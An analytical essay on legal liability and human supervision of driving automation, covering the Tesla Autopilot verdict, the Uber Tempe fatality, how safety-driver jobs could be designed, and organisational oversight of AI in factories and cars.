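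In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The compensation covers only Tesla's share of the harm, so the jury valued the total harm at about $129 million. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

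Tesla appealed, and in November 2026 it was still arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

The punitive damages are the part of the verdict most vulnerable on appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm that supports Tesla's appeal, argues that Florida reserves such damages for misconduct comparable to criminal manslaughter. It says they don't fit a manufacturer that met industry standards, worked to reduce misuse and was less at fault than the driver. It relies on a 2025 case in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over the Delray Beach crash, where a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck.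 The foundation would allow at most one dollar of punitive damages per dollar of compensation, or about $43 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the whole judgment overturned but would otherwise accept a ratio of three to one. That would be about $128 million.

### Dividing the incentive

The jury's figures can show how the division of liability affects a carmaker's decisions. Suppose better driver monitoring would cost the maker $60 million for every crash like this one that it prevented. Each crash does $129 million of harm, so the monitoring would prevent more harm than it costs. But if drivers alone are liable, the maker saves nothing in damages by installing it. If the maker pays a third of the harm, it saves $43 million per crash, which is still less than the monitoring costs. Leaving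 aside reputation and sales, the maker has a financial reason to install it only if it expects to pay more than about 47% of the harm.

Making the driver pay more does not solve this. McGee's 67% share of the damages comes to about $86 million, far more than almost any driver or ordinary insurance policy could pay. Once an award exceeds everything a driver owns, increasing it gives him no further reason to watch the road.

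If the maker paid for every crash, drivers would have less reason to be careful, though they would still risk their own lives and, in serious cases, prosecution. Probably few drivers know how a court would divide the blame, so the effect on their attention may be small. The effect might grow if makers advertised that they would cover any crash.

A general weakness of shared liability is that when two parties' shares add up to 100%, neither pays the full cost of its own carelessness. Punitive damages can correct this for the maker. They brought Tesla's total to $243 million, nearly twice the total harm. That would be excessive if makers paid for every crash they could have prevented, but it could be about right if they escaped paying for half of them. However, courts award punitive damages to punish, not to make up for crashes that makers didn't pay for.

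Business groups predict that large jury awards will make cars less safe. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which an insurers' association joined, argues that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several more. The groups expect carmakers to respond by leaving such features out. They also say that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused false alarms, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

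The Chamber's argument is reasonable for automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes without the driver having to do anything. It is less convincing for automatic steering, since IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond what emergency braking already does. If carmakers offered less automatic steering, drivers might lose mainly convenience. One of the missing features, a block on using the system on unsuitable roads, also already existed in General Motors' Super Cruise, as the plaintiffs pointed out.

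### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects to how people assign blame when automation fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and its maker at the human's expense. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447. Arizona's prosecution of the test driver of an Uber car raised the same question about how much blame the driver deserved.

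Partial automation may also make drivers feel less responsible, even though their legal duty stays the same. George and colleagues cite research in which people felt less like the cause of events as automation increased, and people who don't feel they caused something are less willing to accept moral responsibility for it.

One reply is that drivers accept this duty knowingly. Every time a driver switched on Autosteer, McGee's car displayed an instruction to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. McGee is also a poor example of a moral crumple zone. He could have seen the junction for 11 seconds, he was choosing his own speed, and he said that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, and the jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla.

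The reply is weaker for a driver who was trying to do the job. On the Swedish test track, some drivers had their eyes on the road and still hit the obstacle, even after a class about the car's limits. Someone can sincerely agree to watch a machine for two hours and be unable to do it, as Mackworth's volunteers were. A driver's agreement may make it fair to blame him for picking up a phone, but it is a much weaker reason to blame him for reacting a second too late, because agreeing didn't make him faster.

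## How should the job of watching a machine be designed?

Companies that develop driverless cars pay people to sit at the wheel and take over when the software fails. These test drivers have the same duty as any supervising driver, but their employer decides how long they watch, who sits beside them, what other tasks they have and whether anyone checks on them.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking down. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB blames the operator but also describes how Uber had set up her job.

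### The crash in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own experimental driving system. On the evening of March 18, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone in the car on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, outside a crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

While the system drove, Uber required its operators to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard.

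A camera inside the car filmed Vasquez. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put a phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

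| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency, but holds back braking and gives no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
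| 0.02 | Switches off as she steers | Starts to steer |

The software detected Herzberg early but did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay in braking because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to lessen the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies.

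It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test with a real car and a dummy also found that the standard Volvo would have avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

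Uber's system alerted Vasquez a fifth of a second before impact, while Volvo's would have warned her 2.5 seconds before. If she had reacted to Volvo's warning within 1.5 seconds and braked as hard as the road allowed, the car would have been going less than 15 mph when it reached Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

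### Which causes were part of the job?

The board named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. Uber banned phones at the wheel and covered the ban in its training. The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation, because the show started streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The board called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. That is plausible, since she had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving, but streaming a show was also deliberate misuse.

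Uber's decisions made this misuse easy and unlikely to be discovered. When Vasquez started training, each test car carried two people, one at the wheel and one recording events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It reasoned that the new tablet made recording simple enough, and the change let it run more cars.

Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but the change also left operators with no colleague in the car to see what they did. Supervisors could watch the video but rarely did unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks caught 18 operators using phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the rest, though its own policy called for dismissal. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's video. She had received a performance reward a few months earlier,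 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

The board also criticized the tablet because a lone operator had to look away from the road to use it. That is a fair criticism of the job, but the tablet played no part in this crash, since Vasquez had not touched it for 19 minutes.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed almost everything the board criticized.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
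|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Who records events | The person at the wheel | The passenger |
| Checks on attention | Occasional video review, usually after a report | A camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break required after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break required after 2 |
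| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Braking by Uber's system | Delayed one second, and hard only if it could prevent a crash | Immediate, even if it only softens the impact |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber made all these changes at once and then drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so we can't tell from its later record which of them helped. At the time of the crash, Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes, so neither the old break rule nor the new one would have applied. Working emergency braking would probably have saved Herzberg regardless of what Vasquez was doing. A second employee or a camera that sounded a chime would probably have stopped Vasquez from watching a show, or at least from looking down 23 times in three minutes.

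### The prosecution

Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber shared the blame because a crash would eventually happen once it put her in the car without a second employee.

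Vasquez's lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at. They said she was reading Uber's staff messages on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. But she had told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet's records contradict her claim that she was using it. If the lawyers were right, the distraction came from the job itself, but Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no trial tested their account.

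The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, but Uber's procedures gave her four jobs. Vasquez is still a weak example of Elish's moral crumple zone, because she was watching television on her phone and could have put it away. But most of the contributing causes the board listed concerned her employer, and only she was criminally charged.

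### Breaks

Most of the evidence on how to design monitoring jobs comes from laboratories and other occupations, so it has to be adapted to cars with some care.

If watching exhausts people, the simplest remedy is to give them breaks. Mackworth's volunteers needed one after 30 minutes, but Uber's stricter rule still allowed two hours at the wheel.

An employer who copied Mackworth's schedule of half an hour on and half an hour off would need two operators for every car, which costs as much as a permanent crew of two. If the two rode together and swapped seats every half hour, the passenger would spend the break recording events. Helton and Russell's results suggest that a change of task is a poor substitute for rest, so the passenger would need real time off, perhaps with the car parked.

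Each change of driver also adds risk, because the new driver knows little about the surrounding traffic at first. Changing places while parked is safer than handing over responsibility at 45 mph. Scheduled breaks don't prevent a rested operator from picking up a phone.

### A second person

A colleague can notice a hazard the driver has missed, remind the driver to watch, and see whether the driver is breaking the rules. If two people each missed 20% of hazards, independently of each other, together they would miss only 4%.

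However, two people may each rely on the other, as the Swedish test drivers relied on the car. If both relax enough that each misses 40%, together they miss 16%, which is barely better than one person alone. If each misses more than about 45%, the two do worse than the single watcher they replaced. Their misses are also unlikely to be independent, because a pedestrian in dark clothes is hard for both people to see.

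A passenger who spots a danger must usually shout and wait for the driver to react, while at 45 mph the car travels about 20 meters a second. A second brake pedal, like those in driving-school cars, would shorten this delay. In Uber's original crews, the passenger also had to attend to a laptop and was never a full-time lookout.

The board considered the second operator a layer of safety that Uber had removed, but it was judging how crews work rather than reporting a measured effect. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, but these help little in comparing one- and two-person crews, because another vehicle struck the Uber car in 33 of them. The cost of a second operator is clearer, since the company pays two people for each car on the road.

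### Handing the driving back

Automation can also return the task to the human at intervals. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tried this in a flight simulation, and people caught more of the automation's failures after doing the automated task themselves for a while. Doing the task by hand gets people actively involved again and interrupts the routine that seems to produce complacency.

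Each interval of manual control probably has to be long enough for the driver to get back into the task. Nineteen minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's system alerted Vasquez that it was switching off. She took over three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet, and turned the system back on after ten seconds. She could take over promptly when alerted, but ten seconds of control did not keep her watching afterwards.

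Ten minutes of manual driving in every hour would reduce a company's software testing time by a sixth. It would also add handovers, which carry some risk, particularly if the driver is no longer alert. The car should therefore hand over control on an easy stretch of road, with plenty of warning. Some researchers propose that the driver and the car share the steering continuously instead, which avoids abrupt handovers.

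### Planted tests

Airport security staff face a similar problem, since almost no bag contains a bomb. X-ray machines at many airports therefore insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The screener must report the weapon and then learns that it was a test. The tests make targets less rare and give the screener feedback, and the employer learns which screeners miss weapons. The employer can also base a bonus for vigilance on the tests, as in the pay scheme that Yin, Su and Li analyzed.

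Testing drivers with fake hazards is harder than testing X-ray screeners, because the car keeps moving while the driver decides what to do. An employer can't put a real obstacle on a public highway, and a fake pedestrian on the windshield could make the driver brake hard in front of a truck. A small light on the dashboard is safe, but it tests whether the driver notices the light, not whether they notice hazards on the road. Realistic tests are practical on a closed course, but there the driver knows that something is likely to happen.

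Measuring an individual this way also takes many tests. To be 95% confident that an operator misses fewer than one test in ten, an employer needs about 30 tests without a miss. At two tests an hour and four hours at the wheel per shift, that takes nearly four shifts, and the operator's attention may have changed by then.

### Feedback from real traffic

Ordinary traffic can test a driver's attention without planted events. If the car detects a pedestrian and a camera shows that the driver never looked toward her, the driver has failed the test. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*. Seven people took turns as safety driver for 25 laps of a route through Sydney. At a busy junction, the system compared the direction of the driver's head with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians,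 giving half weight to those at the edge of the driver's view. It rated attention as low on ten laps and regular on fifteen.

These ratings are relative because the method sorts laps into two groups by similarity, so it would have produced a "low" group even if every driver had been alert. Gerling Konrad and colleagues report that attention fell as drivers got used to the car. This fits the other evidence on complacency, but the study had only seven participants.

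The design also has two weaknesses that matter for a case like Tempe. It uses only the left-right angle of the head, so it could miss a driver who faces forward and looks down. It also relies on the car's sensors to list what the driver should have seen. A driver who misses something the sensors also missed will get a perfect score, although that is when the driver is most needed. An employer could partly fix this by having someone review a sample of the video.

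Simpler feedback, which also helped Mackworth's volunteers, is already practical. Uber's later camera system sounded an immediate chime for drivers and gave supervisors a recording to discuss with them. But the chime gives drivers feedback only on where they were looking, and someone has to spend time on the recordings. Constant filming may also drive away people the company wants to keep.

### Selection and training

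Uber selected and trained its operators. It required a fairly clean driving record and gave at least three weeks of instruction, with written and practical tests. On a closed course, trainees encountered motorized dummies that stepped out like jaywalking pedestrians. Vasquez had therefore practiced for almost the same hazard she failed to see. The board found no fault with her knowledge of the system.

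Training can teach people what the car is likely to miss and how to brake or swerve, but many drivers on the Swedish test track crashed even after taking such a class. Bahner's results suggest that companies should include automation failures in training and repeat them at intervals. This requires instructors and takes drivers off the road during training.

It is harder to use evidence to choose people for this job. A driving record doesn't show how well someone can watch an automated system for hours. Employers could test candidates on a long watching task, but a good score may predict little about how well they watch the road on a route they have already traveled dozens of times.

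### Extra duties, and the objection to them

If boredom is the problem, the driver needs something to do. The driver could name each hazard aloud, such as "cyclist on the right" or "car stopped ahead". This makes the driver search the road actively and lets a colleague or a microphone detect when the commentary stops. Train crews in Japan similarly point at signals and call out what the signals show.

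Added tasks can also distract the driver. Uber's tablet was an added task, and at 45 mph a car travels 40 meters during a two-second touch, while the driver's eyes are off the road. Buckley found that even a task that keeps people awake can reduce their attention. A driver who is busy describing a cyclist aloud may be slower to notice the car behind him.

The objection rules out duties that take the driver's eyes or thoughts off the road, but it is much weaker against duties that can only be done by watching the road. Drivers can still come to do even these without thinking, as with the log-keeping that Bainbridge described. Limiting the commentary to things the car might handle badly would help, because there are fewer of them and identifying them takes some judgment. Employers could test this cheaply by giving the duty to half their operators and comparing how early each half reacts to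 a staged failure on a test track.

### Test drivers and robotaxi monitors today

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group that includes Toyota, GM and Ford, published the main industry guidance, AVSC (2019), in the same month as the board's report on Tempe. The guidance covers how test drivers are selected, trained, introduced to public roads and periodically re-evaluated. It makes safe operation the driver's only responsibility, according to Autonomous Vehicle International's *OEMs collaborate to develop automated vehicle safety driver procedures* (2019), which would rule out a job like the one Uber gave Vasquez. SAE International's *J3018* (2020) then included the guidance in a recommended practice for testing on public roads. But companies use the guidance voluntarily, so it doesn't show how they run their fleets.

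Javier Medrano, who ran a Tesla test fleet in Houston and is suing over his dismissal, alleges that he had to oversee 38 operators when the company's own limit was 15 (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*). He also says that the cars ran around the clock in three shifts, and that he worked up to 80 hours a week and once took a call about a crash in his sleep. Uber's Tempe center had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor, which is close to the limit Medrano cites. A reasonable ratio is therefore no protection if supervisors don't look at what the operators are doing.

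More worryingly, the lawsuit alleges that Tesla trained operators to wait until the last possible moment to intervene so that it could collect data, according to SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*. If this is true, Tesla was asking for the same delay that caused crashes on the Swedish test track. Engineers learn more when the software has time to correct a mistake, but waiting leaves the operator less distance to brake. Companies can often avoid this trade-off by having operators intervene early and simulating afterwards what the car would have done.

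Robotaxi companies have also moved the watcher out of the car. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Tesla began running some robotaxis in Austin with no monitor inside, but with safety monitors following in other cars. A monitor in a following car has company and, at least if he is driving, something to do. But he sees the road from farther back and can't simply reach for the robotaxi's brake.

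Other staff work remotely. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at a time. They answer requests from cars that are stuck or unsure, so they struggle more often with a rush of work than with boredom. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 produced more requests than they could handle. The consortium's newest guidance, AVSC (2026), covers how to train and assess these workers.

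The job can also injure the person doing it. Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 injuries in three cities in 2025, mostly from hard braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver missed more than 150 days of work. At least two of the cars had braked hard for no clear reason. Uber had delayed its system's braking to avoid such false alarms, but this shifted the risk to people outside the car, such as the pedestrian its test car killed in Tempe.

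### What private drivers can use

Private drivers have no shifts, colleagues or employer, so nobody can carry out several of these measures for them. The car can do some of what an employer would, if the carmaker accepts that this will annoy customers.

| Measure | In a private car |
|---|---|
| Breaks | The car can suggest one or limit how long the automation stays on, but the driver decides whether to rest |
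| Second person | Only if there is a passenger, who has no training and may be a distraction |
| Returning control | The car can do this on a schedule, or the driver can choose to |
| Planted tests | Harmless signals only, with no employer to act on the results |
| Feedback | Immediate alerts and a summary after the trip |
| Selection | None beyond a driving license |
| Training | A lesson at purchase and short reminders, which the driver may skip |
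| Calling out hazards | Possible, but few people will do it alone for long |

Periodically returning control to the human is the method that best suits cars, because it needs no second person and licensed drivers already know how to drive. A carmaker could have the automation hand over control for ten minutes of every hour, on an empty stretch of highway. Drivers who paid for the system to relax would dislike this, and some would buy a competitor's car, so a single manufacturer has little reason to try it first.

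Private drivers have some advantages over professionals. Many use the automation for a half-hour commute, whereas an operator may repeat one loop for a whole shift. Private drivers can also switch it off when they feel their attention slipping, without losing test data or explaining themselves to a supervisor. On a long drive home at night, however, private drivers are at a disadvantage. An employer can send a tired operator home, as Uber's supervisors were supposed to do, but a tired private driver often keeps going because he wants to get home.

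## What must the organisation around the human supervisor do?

An employee can be rested, trained and alert and still have little control over the machine she supervises, because her employer may not have told her whether she can overrule the machine, or may ignore the faults she reports. Thomas Herrmann, who studies work and information technology at the University of Bochum, and the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer made this argument in a 2023 journal article, first published online in 2022.

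Designers often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person can check and change what an AI does. Herrmann and Pfeiffer argue that whether this works depends mainly on the organization's practices, and much less on the individual worker. Their concept of "keeping the organization in the loop" covers the management measures and shared habits that enable and permit workers to control an AI. It also means that the organization keeps asking how much of its own coordination the AI should take over.

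### Two car factories

Their evidence comes from predictive maintenance, in which software searches sensor data for signs that a machine will soon fail. They re-analyzed material from two earlier studies in the German car industry.

| | Chassis division | Van factory |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,500 | About 15,000 |
| Year of the study | 2017 | 2016 |
| Interviews | 4 | 28, plus workplace observations, four group discussions and six workshops |
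| How the system came in | From the bottom up | From the top down |

In the chassis division, the people who ran the machines received the warnings and discussed false alarms at team meetings. The four interviews, with a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner, yielded a list of 77 challenges. In the van factory, managers decided to control all the robots centrally from headquarters. This required much coordination and led to many technical problems, some of them expensive.

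This makes the top-down approach look worse, but the two sites also differed in size and goals. The van factory study covered digital technology in general, with predictive maintenance as only one topic. The chassis division also provides limited evidence about AI. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) reports that experienced staff there initially wrote the rules that triggered a warning, and that machine learning was a planned improvement.

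### One warning, four loops

Herrmann and Pfeiffer distinguish four loops of work around an AI. Suppose the software in a car plant warns that a pipe on an assembly machine is about to leak.

The operator has to decide how seriously to take each warning. In the chassis division this meant going to look at the machine, which took time, and early in the project many warnings had no real cause, so operators collected warnings and dealt with the urgent ones first. If an operator can't tell whether a pipe is failing, he raises it at a maintenance meeting.

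**Adjusting the AI.** Any warning may also mean that the software itself needs maintenance. If the pipe is sound, someone may delete a faulty sensor reading or change the threshold for a warning. If such errors accumulate, the company may have to call back the developers to retrain the system on new data. The operator in the chassis division could not do this alone and needed the master craftsman, specialist workshops and a "key user", an employee with special responsibility for the system.

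The organisation must still do the original task that the warning serves, which in a plant is keeping the machine working. A mechanic might patch the pipe today and replace it a week later along with a larger part of the machine. Someone must find the spare part and a free specialist and, if the repair falls on a weekend, may have to negotiate with the works council, which represents the employees. During the repair, the mechanic can also see how worn the pipe is and so judge how good the warning was.

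**Handling changes in context.** If a supplier starts delivering a slightly different coolant or seal that still meets the specification, the sensor readings shift, and software trained on the old readings may give wrong warnings even though nobody has changed it. New sensors, suppliers or contracts can have similar effects. Herrmann and Pfeiffer consider this loop the strongest reason the work never ends, since an AI that suits the plant today may not suit it next year.

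The loops depend on each other. If mechanics replace a part whenever the software tells them to, nobody finds out whether the old part would have failed. The plant can find out by ignoring some warnings that seem false, but a wrong guess could shut down production, so an operator can't take that risk on his own authority.

### Who may overrule the machine, and who pays if they are wrong?

Herrmann and Pfeiffer want the organization to decide in advance who receives a warning, who may reject it and who may pass it on. These decisions involve power as well as expertise. Herrmann reports that managers in the chassis division worried that operators would manipulate the thresholds to give themselves less work, so the managers considered letting only a few key users change the system. Operators objected that key users knew too little about the individual machines, and others feared that the key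 users would be overburdened.

The operators know the machines best, but they also gain the most from fewer warnings. One compromise is to let an experienced operator try out a change and have someone else decide whether to make it permanent. The chassis division had such a procedure.

The right to overrule a machine is worth little if using it can endanger one's career. Herrmann and Pfeiffer say that no single employee should be held responsible for a failure if he stayed within limits the organisation had clearly set. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that stopping the line to inspect a part costs €2,000 and ignoring a real fault costs €50,000. The company should then ignore any warning that has less than a 4% chance of being right.

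If a type of warning is right 2% of the time, ignoring it costs €1,000 on average, while an inspection costs €2,000. But an operator who gets the blame for breakdowns, and none for unnecessary stops, will inspect every time. If his boss judges him only by lost production, he may ignore a warning that is right 20% of the time, at an average cost of €10,000. He has the formal right to decide in both cases, but the way his employer assigns blame determines what he does.

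The calculation also requires knowing how often the warnings are right. This is one reason operators in the chassis division had to document how they responded to each warning.

*Keeping the organization in the loop* (Herrmann, 2025), a short paper on human oversight of AI, adds practical conditions. Workers need enough time to check the AI, and colleagues must be able to tell whether someone's intervention is still in force. Managers should also notice when workers keep making the same correction, because that suggests the AI needs changing. If managers don't notice, workers will have to keep correcting the AI indefinitely.

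### Who retrains it, and when?

An AI that learns from new data could in principle change every day. Herrmann and Pfeiffer point out that a company may prefer to freeze it for a while, for technical, financial or legal reasons. Frequent changes make the system harder for its supervisors to predict, but a long freeze leaves known errors in place.

Retraining also makes it harder to trace responsibility. If a customer returns a defective part weeks later, the manufacturer may have to reconstruct how the software was set when the plant made it. It can do so only if someone decided beforehand to keep a record. Crash investigators face the same problem with cars.

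### An economic model with almost no organization in it

Herrmann and Pfeiffer criticise the model of Athey, Bryan and Gans, in which people make less effort as the machine improves. They grant that the model treats the choice between human and machine authority as a problem for organisations, but object that the paper mentions the organisation as such only once, in the introduction, and otherwise analyses single decisions by individuals working with an AI.

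The criticism describes the model accurately. The model's organization consists of one principal, who assigns authority without having to negotiate with anyone. There are no colleagues, and the human can't report a fault and get it fixed. This last omission affects the model's conclusions, because if catching an error leads to a better machine later, attention is worth more to the company than the model allows. The worker gets little of this extra benefit, so the gap between his effort and the effort the company wants is also wider than in the model.

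The complaint is less fair as a criticism of the model's purpose. Athey told Miller that organizations need to change how they motivate people when an AI does part of their job, and that models can help them think through how their choices interact. A model can do this because it leaves out most of the organization. The model makes the testable prediction that operators will inspect less carefully as false alarms and missed faults become rarer, even if the company changes none of its rules or meetings.

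The case studies make no comparable prediction. They list what an organization has to settle, but don't show which of the 77 challenges matters most or what happens to people's effort once the system works well. They do show, as the model does not, that managers might distrust the operators who know the machines best and that a repair might have to wait for the works council.

### Does the concept hold outside these factories?

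Herrmann later studied a pump manufacturer whose customer service team uses machine learning to detect unusual sensor readings. Service technicians and data analysts work out together why the AI has flagged a reading. If they find a good reason, they add a rule to a simpler, conventional warning system, which can show exactly why it raised an alarm. Herrmann reports that this extra work makes the team feel in control. It also teaches the technicians about data and the analysts about pumps.

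Medicine is a more distant comparison. In *Keeping the Organization in the Loop as a General Concept*, Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2023) compared the loops in their framework with published research on AI in radiology. They found considerable overlap, but concluded the framework needed more on whole workflows and on supervision and quality assurance. Their additions include tests whenever a hospital introduces a new algorithm and rules about who may modify one.

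Other sources suggest that hospitals do face these problems. Unclear workflows, misaligned incentives and worries about liability have slowed the adoption of AI that assists radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. AHRA, an association of medical imaging managers, warns that a regulator's clearance does not guarantee that an AI will keep performing well, so a hospital still has to test it locally and monitor it afterwards.

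This evidence supports the claim that organisations must deal with these questions, but not the stronger claim that dealing with them well keeps a human in control. Neither factory study measured whether any practice reduced missed faults, false alarms or wrong decisions to overrule the software. The radiology study applied its own categories to other people's research, so it can show that the categories fit, but not that the practices work.

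Herrmann acknowledges much of this. He says that the ten ways of organizing work with AI he describes lack empirical support, and that methods for measuring success are still missing. He judges the ten mostly by how much autonomy, communication and learning they give people. By that standard, a bottom-up approach will nearly always beat central control, whether or not it leads to fewer breakdowns. In the 2025 paper, he also concedes that human oversight can make results worse, since people working with an AI don't always do better than an AI that takes the lead.

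He says that nobody can assume people will be willing to oversee an AI, and he leaves open what would motivate them to do it. Athey and her colleagues started from that question.

The Tempe crash is probably better evidence for the concept than either factory, because Uber's operator had full authority to brake but apparently nobody reviewed her video. But it is a single case, and she was breaking a rule she knew.

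### The four loops in a private car

Herrmann and Pfeiffer did not study drivers, so applying their loops to driving goes beyond their findings. A private driver has no employer, so the carmaker and the regulator have to do what an employer would do.

| Loop | In the factory | In a private car |
|---|---|---|
| Using the output | The operator inspects the machine and accepts or rejects the warning | The driver watches the road and takes over if necessary |
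| Adjusting the AI | Operators, craftsmen, key users and developers | The carmaker, through software updates |
| Doing the original task | Keeping the machine running | Reaching the destination without hurting anyone |
| Handling changes in context | New suppliers, materials and contracts | Roadworks, changed road layouts, outdated maps and new laws |

The biggest difference is how much time the supervisor has to respond. A maintenance warning doesn't change the machine until someone acts on it, so the operator can raise his doubts at a meeting first. A car acts without waiting for approval, and the driver may have three seconds to overrule it. The carmaker must therefore make clear beforehand whatever the driver needs to know about the system's limits.

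Drivers are always allowed to overrule the machine, but it is harder for them to know what an intervention has done. Herrmann's point that people must be able to tell whether an intervention is still in force therefore applies to a single driver as well. George McGee, for example, expected his car to stop for a parked vehicle even though his foot was on the accelerator.

Taking over unnecessarily usually makes the drive only a little less comfortable, while failing to take over when needed may kill someone. This difference ought to encourage drivers to intervene early, but drivers who trust the car do not consider whether they need to.

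Retraining is harder for a carmaker than for a factory. When a carmaker changes the software, some of what drivers have learned about how the car behaves may no longer be true. A plant can explain a change at the next shift meeting, but a carmaker has to reach every owner with a message that many will dismiss unread. It could release changes in larger, less frequent batches and tell drivers plainly which situations the car now handles differently. An urgent safety fix should not wait for the next batch.

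The driver of a private car is also further removed from the people who can change the software. In the chassis division, the operator who rejected a warning could explain his reasons to the people who adjusted the software. A driver who grabs the wheel rarely explains why, and the carmaker learns about it only if the car records what happened and sends the data. Hospitals can test an AI on their own patients before they rely on it, but a car owner has no safe way to test how the car responds at 70 mph to a stopped vehicle.

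### Crashes the carmaker doesn't hear about

The NTSB's 2026 report shows how easily a carmaker can go weeks without the crash information it needs to improve its system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB asked for information.

Both cars could send data to Ford, but the data did not include whether the airbags had deployed. The cars also had a feature that uses the driver's phone to call 911 after a crash. This feature was probably switched off in San Antonio. In Philadelphia it called 911, but the crash data sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

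The cars' records had gaps too. The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car did not record the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and the NTSB never found out why the recording was missing. The BlueCruise data the car was sending to Ford had stopped five and a half minutes before impact.

The Philadelphia module kept the two seconds of data that Ford had designed it to keep. But its forward images had very low resolution, and it did not record whether the cruise control that follows speed limits was on. Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from the driver camera's supplier. Without that help, neither the police nor the board could have established that BlueCruise was on in either car.

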